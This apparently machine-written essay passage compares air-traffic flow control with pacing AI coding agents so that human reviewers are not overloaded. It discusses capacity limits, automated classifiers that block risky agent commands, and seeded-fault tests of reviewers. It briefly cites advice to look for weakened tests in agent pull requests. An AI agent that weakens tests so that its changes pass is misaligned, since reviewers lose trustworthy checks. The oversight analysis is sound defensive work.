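Sharing a queue shortens the wait only if any reviewer can take any item. *The optimal number of unreviewed PRs is not zero* (Begeman, 2026), an essay on software teams, estimates that someone who knows a piece of code may review a change in 20 minutes, while someone who doesn't know it takes half a day and notices less. It therefore recommends small teams that each review their own part of the code.

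Begeman also shows why an overload can seem sudden. A team that can review ten pull requests a day has about two open if seven arrive each day. If arrivals rise to 9.5 a day, the number open rises to 19.

None of these averages apply to the company with 120 changes a day. Its load is 200% of the available review time, so the queue would keep growing.

### Counterparts to flow management

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, contains the most direct proposal for a declared review capacity. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend a maximum load for each reviewer in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

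The report also lists warning signs to track, including the age of the queue, the number of approvals per hour, the time spent on each and how often reviewers overrule an agent. A rising approval rate together with shorter reviews would be a reason to act before anyone reports a problem. The report gives no values for the limits.

| Flow management | Counterpart for agents | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
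| Declared capacity | Maximum review minutes per day for each level of risk | Proposed |
| Sector alert | Warning when expected reviews exceed the limit | Proposed |
| Controlled take-off time | Start time for each agent task | Proposed here by analogy |
| Rationing of landing slots | Share of review time for each team | Caps per person in use |
| Rerouting | Automated checks for low-risk work | In use |
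| Opening another sector | More reviewers, or smaller areas of code | In use |

A start time would work like a controlled take-off time. If a reviewer will be free at 14:00 and the agent needs 90 minutes, the task should start at 12:30. Agents' running times are hard to predict, so it would be simpler to start a new task each time a reviewer finishes a review. Begeman recommends a similar limit on open work, which needs no forecast.

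Anthropic already holds back some of its agents' output in this way. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many reports. Flaws that attackers are already using are exempt, much as air ambulances can get priority in a ground delay program. However, the reports Anthropic holds describe flaws its models have already found, so this is closer to queuing finished work than to delaying its start.

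#### Dividing review time between teams

Suppose three teams want agents to make 60, 40 and 20 changes a day, but reviewers can check only 42. If the company divides those 42 reviews in proportion to the teams' requests, the teams get 21, 14 and 7. But if the third team claims to need 60, its share rises to almost 16 and the other teams get fewer. The company would then be rewarding exaggerated requests, which the FAA feared would happen at O'Hare if it divided flights according to airlines' latest plans.

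Fixed shares based on past use would remove that incentive, but would favour established teams over new ones, as slots do at LaGuardia. The company could instead rank tasks by value, which is easier for it than for the FAA because all the teams work for the same employer. It would also need a rule like compression, so that a team doesn't lose by giving up a place it can't use.

#### Sending low-risk work to automated checks

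Reid and colleagues propose that automated rules handle actions that are low-risk and easy to reverse, while people handle those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or have a large effect. Claude Code has moved in this direction. Since August 2026, its default mode on several plans has used software to check each action and block risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to decide.

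More than one in five code reviews on GitHub involve an automated reviewer, according to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*. The guide recommends running an automated review first, so that people can spend their time on problems that require knowledge of the project. It also suggests a ten-minute routine in which a human reviewer looks for weakened tests and duplicated code, then follows the most important change from start to finish.

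### Where the comparison with air traffic fails

Delaying AI agents does less harm than delaying aircraft, so in this respect the case for limits is stronger than in aviation. A delayed flight keeps passengers waiting and may make the same aircraft late for the rest of the day, while an agent task that hasn't started has no crew or connections to disrupt. Some tasks are urgent, such as repairing a failed system, but a company can run those first.

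Flights through a sector differ in how much work they create, but code changes differ more. One may take a minute to review and another a whole day, so a cap on the number of changes doesn't reliably limit reviewers' workload. It also encourages people to combine several changes into one. Naito describes how, when the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where patent offices charged for claims but very little for length, the descriptions grew longer.

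Naito proposes estimating workload by combining several countable features, such as a document's length and its number of claims and references. A submission that is twice the normal size on three equally weighted measures would score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Nobody has checked such a score against actual review times, and AI tools could rewrite submissions to lower their scores. Limiting reviewers' minutes directly is safer. If an item takes longer than expected, the team completes fewer that day but doesn't exceed its hours. Naito proves that this limit protects the reviewers but not the people waiting, because the backlog still grows if work arrives faster than the team can review it.

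Agents can also create more work for the same reviewers. When a reviewer misses a fault, someone has to repair it later and check the repair. In the model of Bartolucci and Vivo, the human time per item is:

Average human time = review time + chance of a missed fault × repair time

Suppose a missed fault takes 60 minutes to repair, and a 20-minute review leaves a 10% chance of missing one. Each change then takes an average of 20 + 6 = 26 minutes. If the reviewer spends only 10 minutes and the chance rises to 40%, the average is 10 + 24 = 34 minutes. The shorter review cuts the team's output from about 32 changes a day to 25. It would save time only if the chance of a missed fault stayed below about 27%.

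Bartolucci and Vivo also find that an overloaded reviewer has reason to check fewer items, because each minute spent on one item delays the rest. Long queues could therefore lead to lighter reviews, and the faults those reviews miss could make the queues longer still. Their paper is theoretical, and the size of the effect depends on how quickly faults become harder to find as review time falls.

Flow managers can limit all the traffic through a sector, but often nobody controls all the work that reaches a reviewer. A company can limit its own agents, and an open-source project can limit what each contributor sends to it. GitHub acknowledges that a project's limit does nothing about someone who opens pull requests in hundreds of projects at once, and is exploring controls that would work across projects. Similarly, Anthropic can pace its own bug reports, but a maintainer may also receive reports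 from every other company and researcher with a capable model.

### The case against holding work back

The main drawback of a limit is that useful work doesn't get done. In the example, the company holds back 78 changes a day. If 95% of them would have been useful and 5% harmful, it gives up about 74 useful changes to avoid 4 harmful ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful change does at least 19 times as much harm as a useful one does good. A bad change to a payment system or a hospital's records could easily do that much harm. A bad change to an internal web page that anyone can restore in a minute probably doesn't, and the company would do better to skip the human review there.

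Delay can also be dangerous, because anyone else who finds a flaw that Anthropic has confirmed but not reported can exploit it. Reporting the flaw to a maintainer who has no time to read the report doesn't fix it, so it is better to help maintainers write and check fixes. Anthropic includes a suggested fix where it can.

A stronger objection is that automated review may work better than human review. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Of the 116 commands the check missed, people caught only six. Its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. Developers at companies using the automated mode produced about 25% more pull requests, although they may have differed from other users in other ways. If these results hold elsewhere, slowing agents down so that people can approve every command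 would sacrifice a lot of output for very little protection.

Naito objects that an automated checker can also be wrong, so someone has to verify it. The same is true of human reviewers, and those in the experiment missed far more. A stronger objection is that the experiment tested only one kind of judgment, because the commands were clearly dangerous from their wording. A code change can pass every test and still be wrong because it lacks a permission check that only the project's developers know it needs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

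Automated checks can also be combined with a limit. Suppose half of the 120 changes are low-risk and no longer need human review. At 20 minutes each, the other 60 would take 1,200 minutes. If an automated first check cuts the human review to 14 minutes, they take 840, which is exactly the time reviewers have, so the company doesn't have to hold any changes back. A year later, with 30% more output, reviewers would have 78 changes to check and less than 11 minutes for each. The company would then have to hold some back again, unless the automated checks had improved too.

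Companies can also test where the limit should be by inserting known faults into the review queue, as Naito and Reid et al. both recommend, and removing any that reviewers miss before the code goes into use. If reviewers find 80% of the faults at 42 changes a day but only 50% at 60, the company has evidence for setting the limit near 42. If they find just as many at 60, it can raise the limit. Such tests are much harder in air traffic control, because a control centre can't create a dangerous conflict between real flights to see whether a busy controller notices it.
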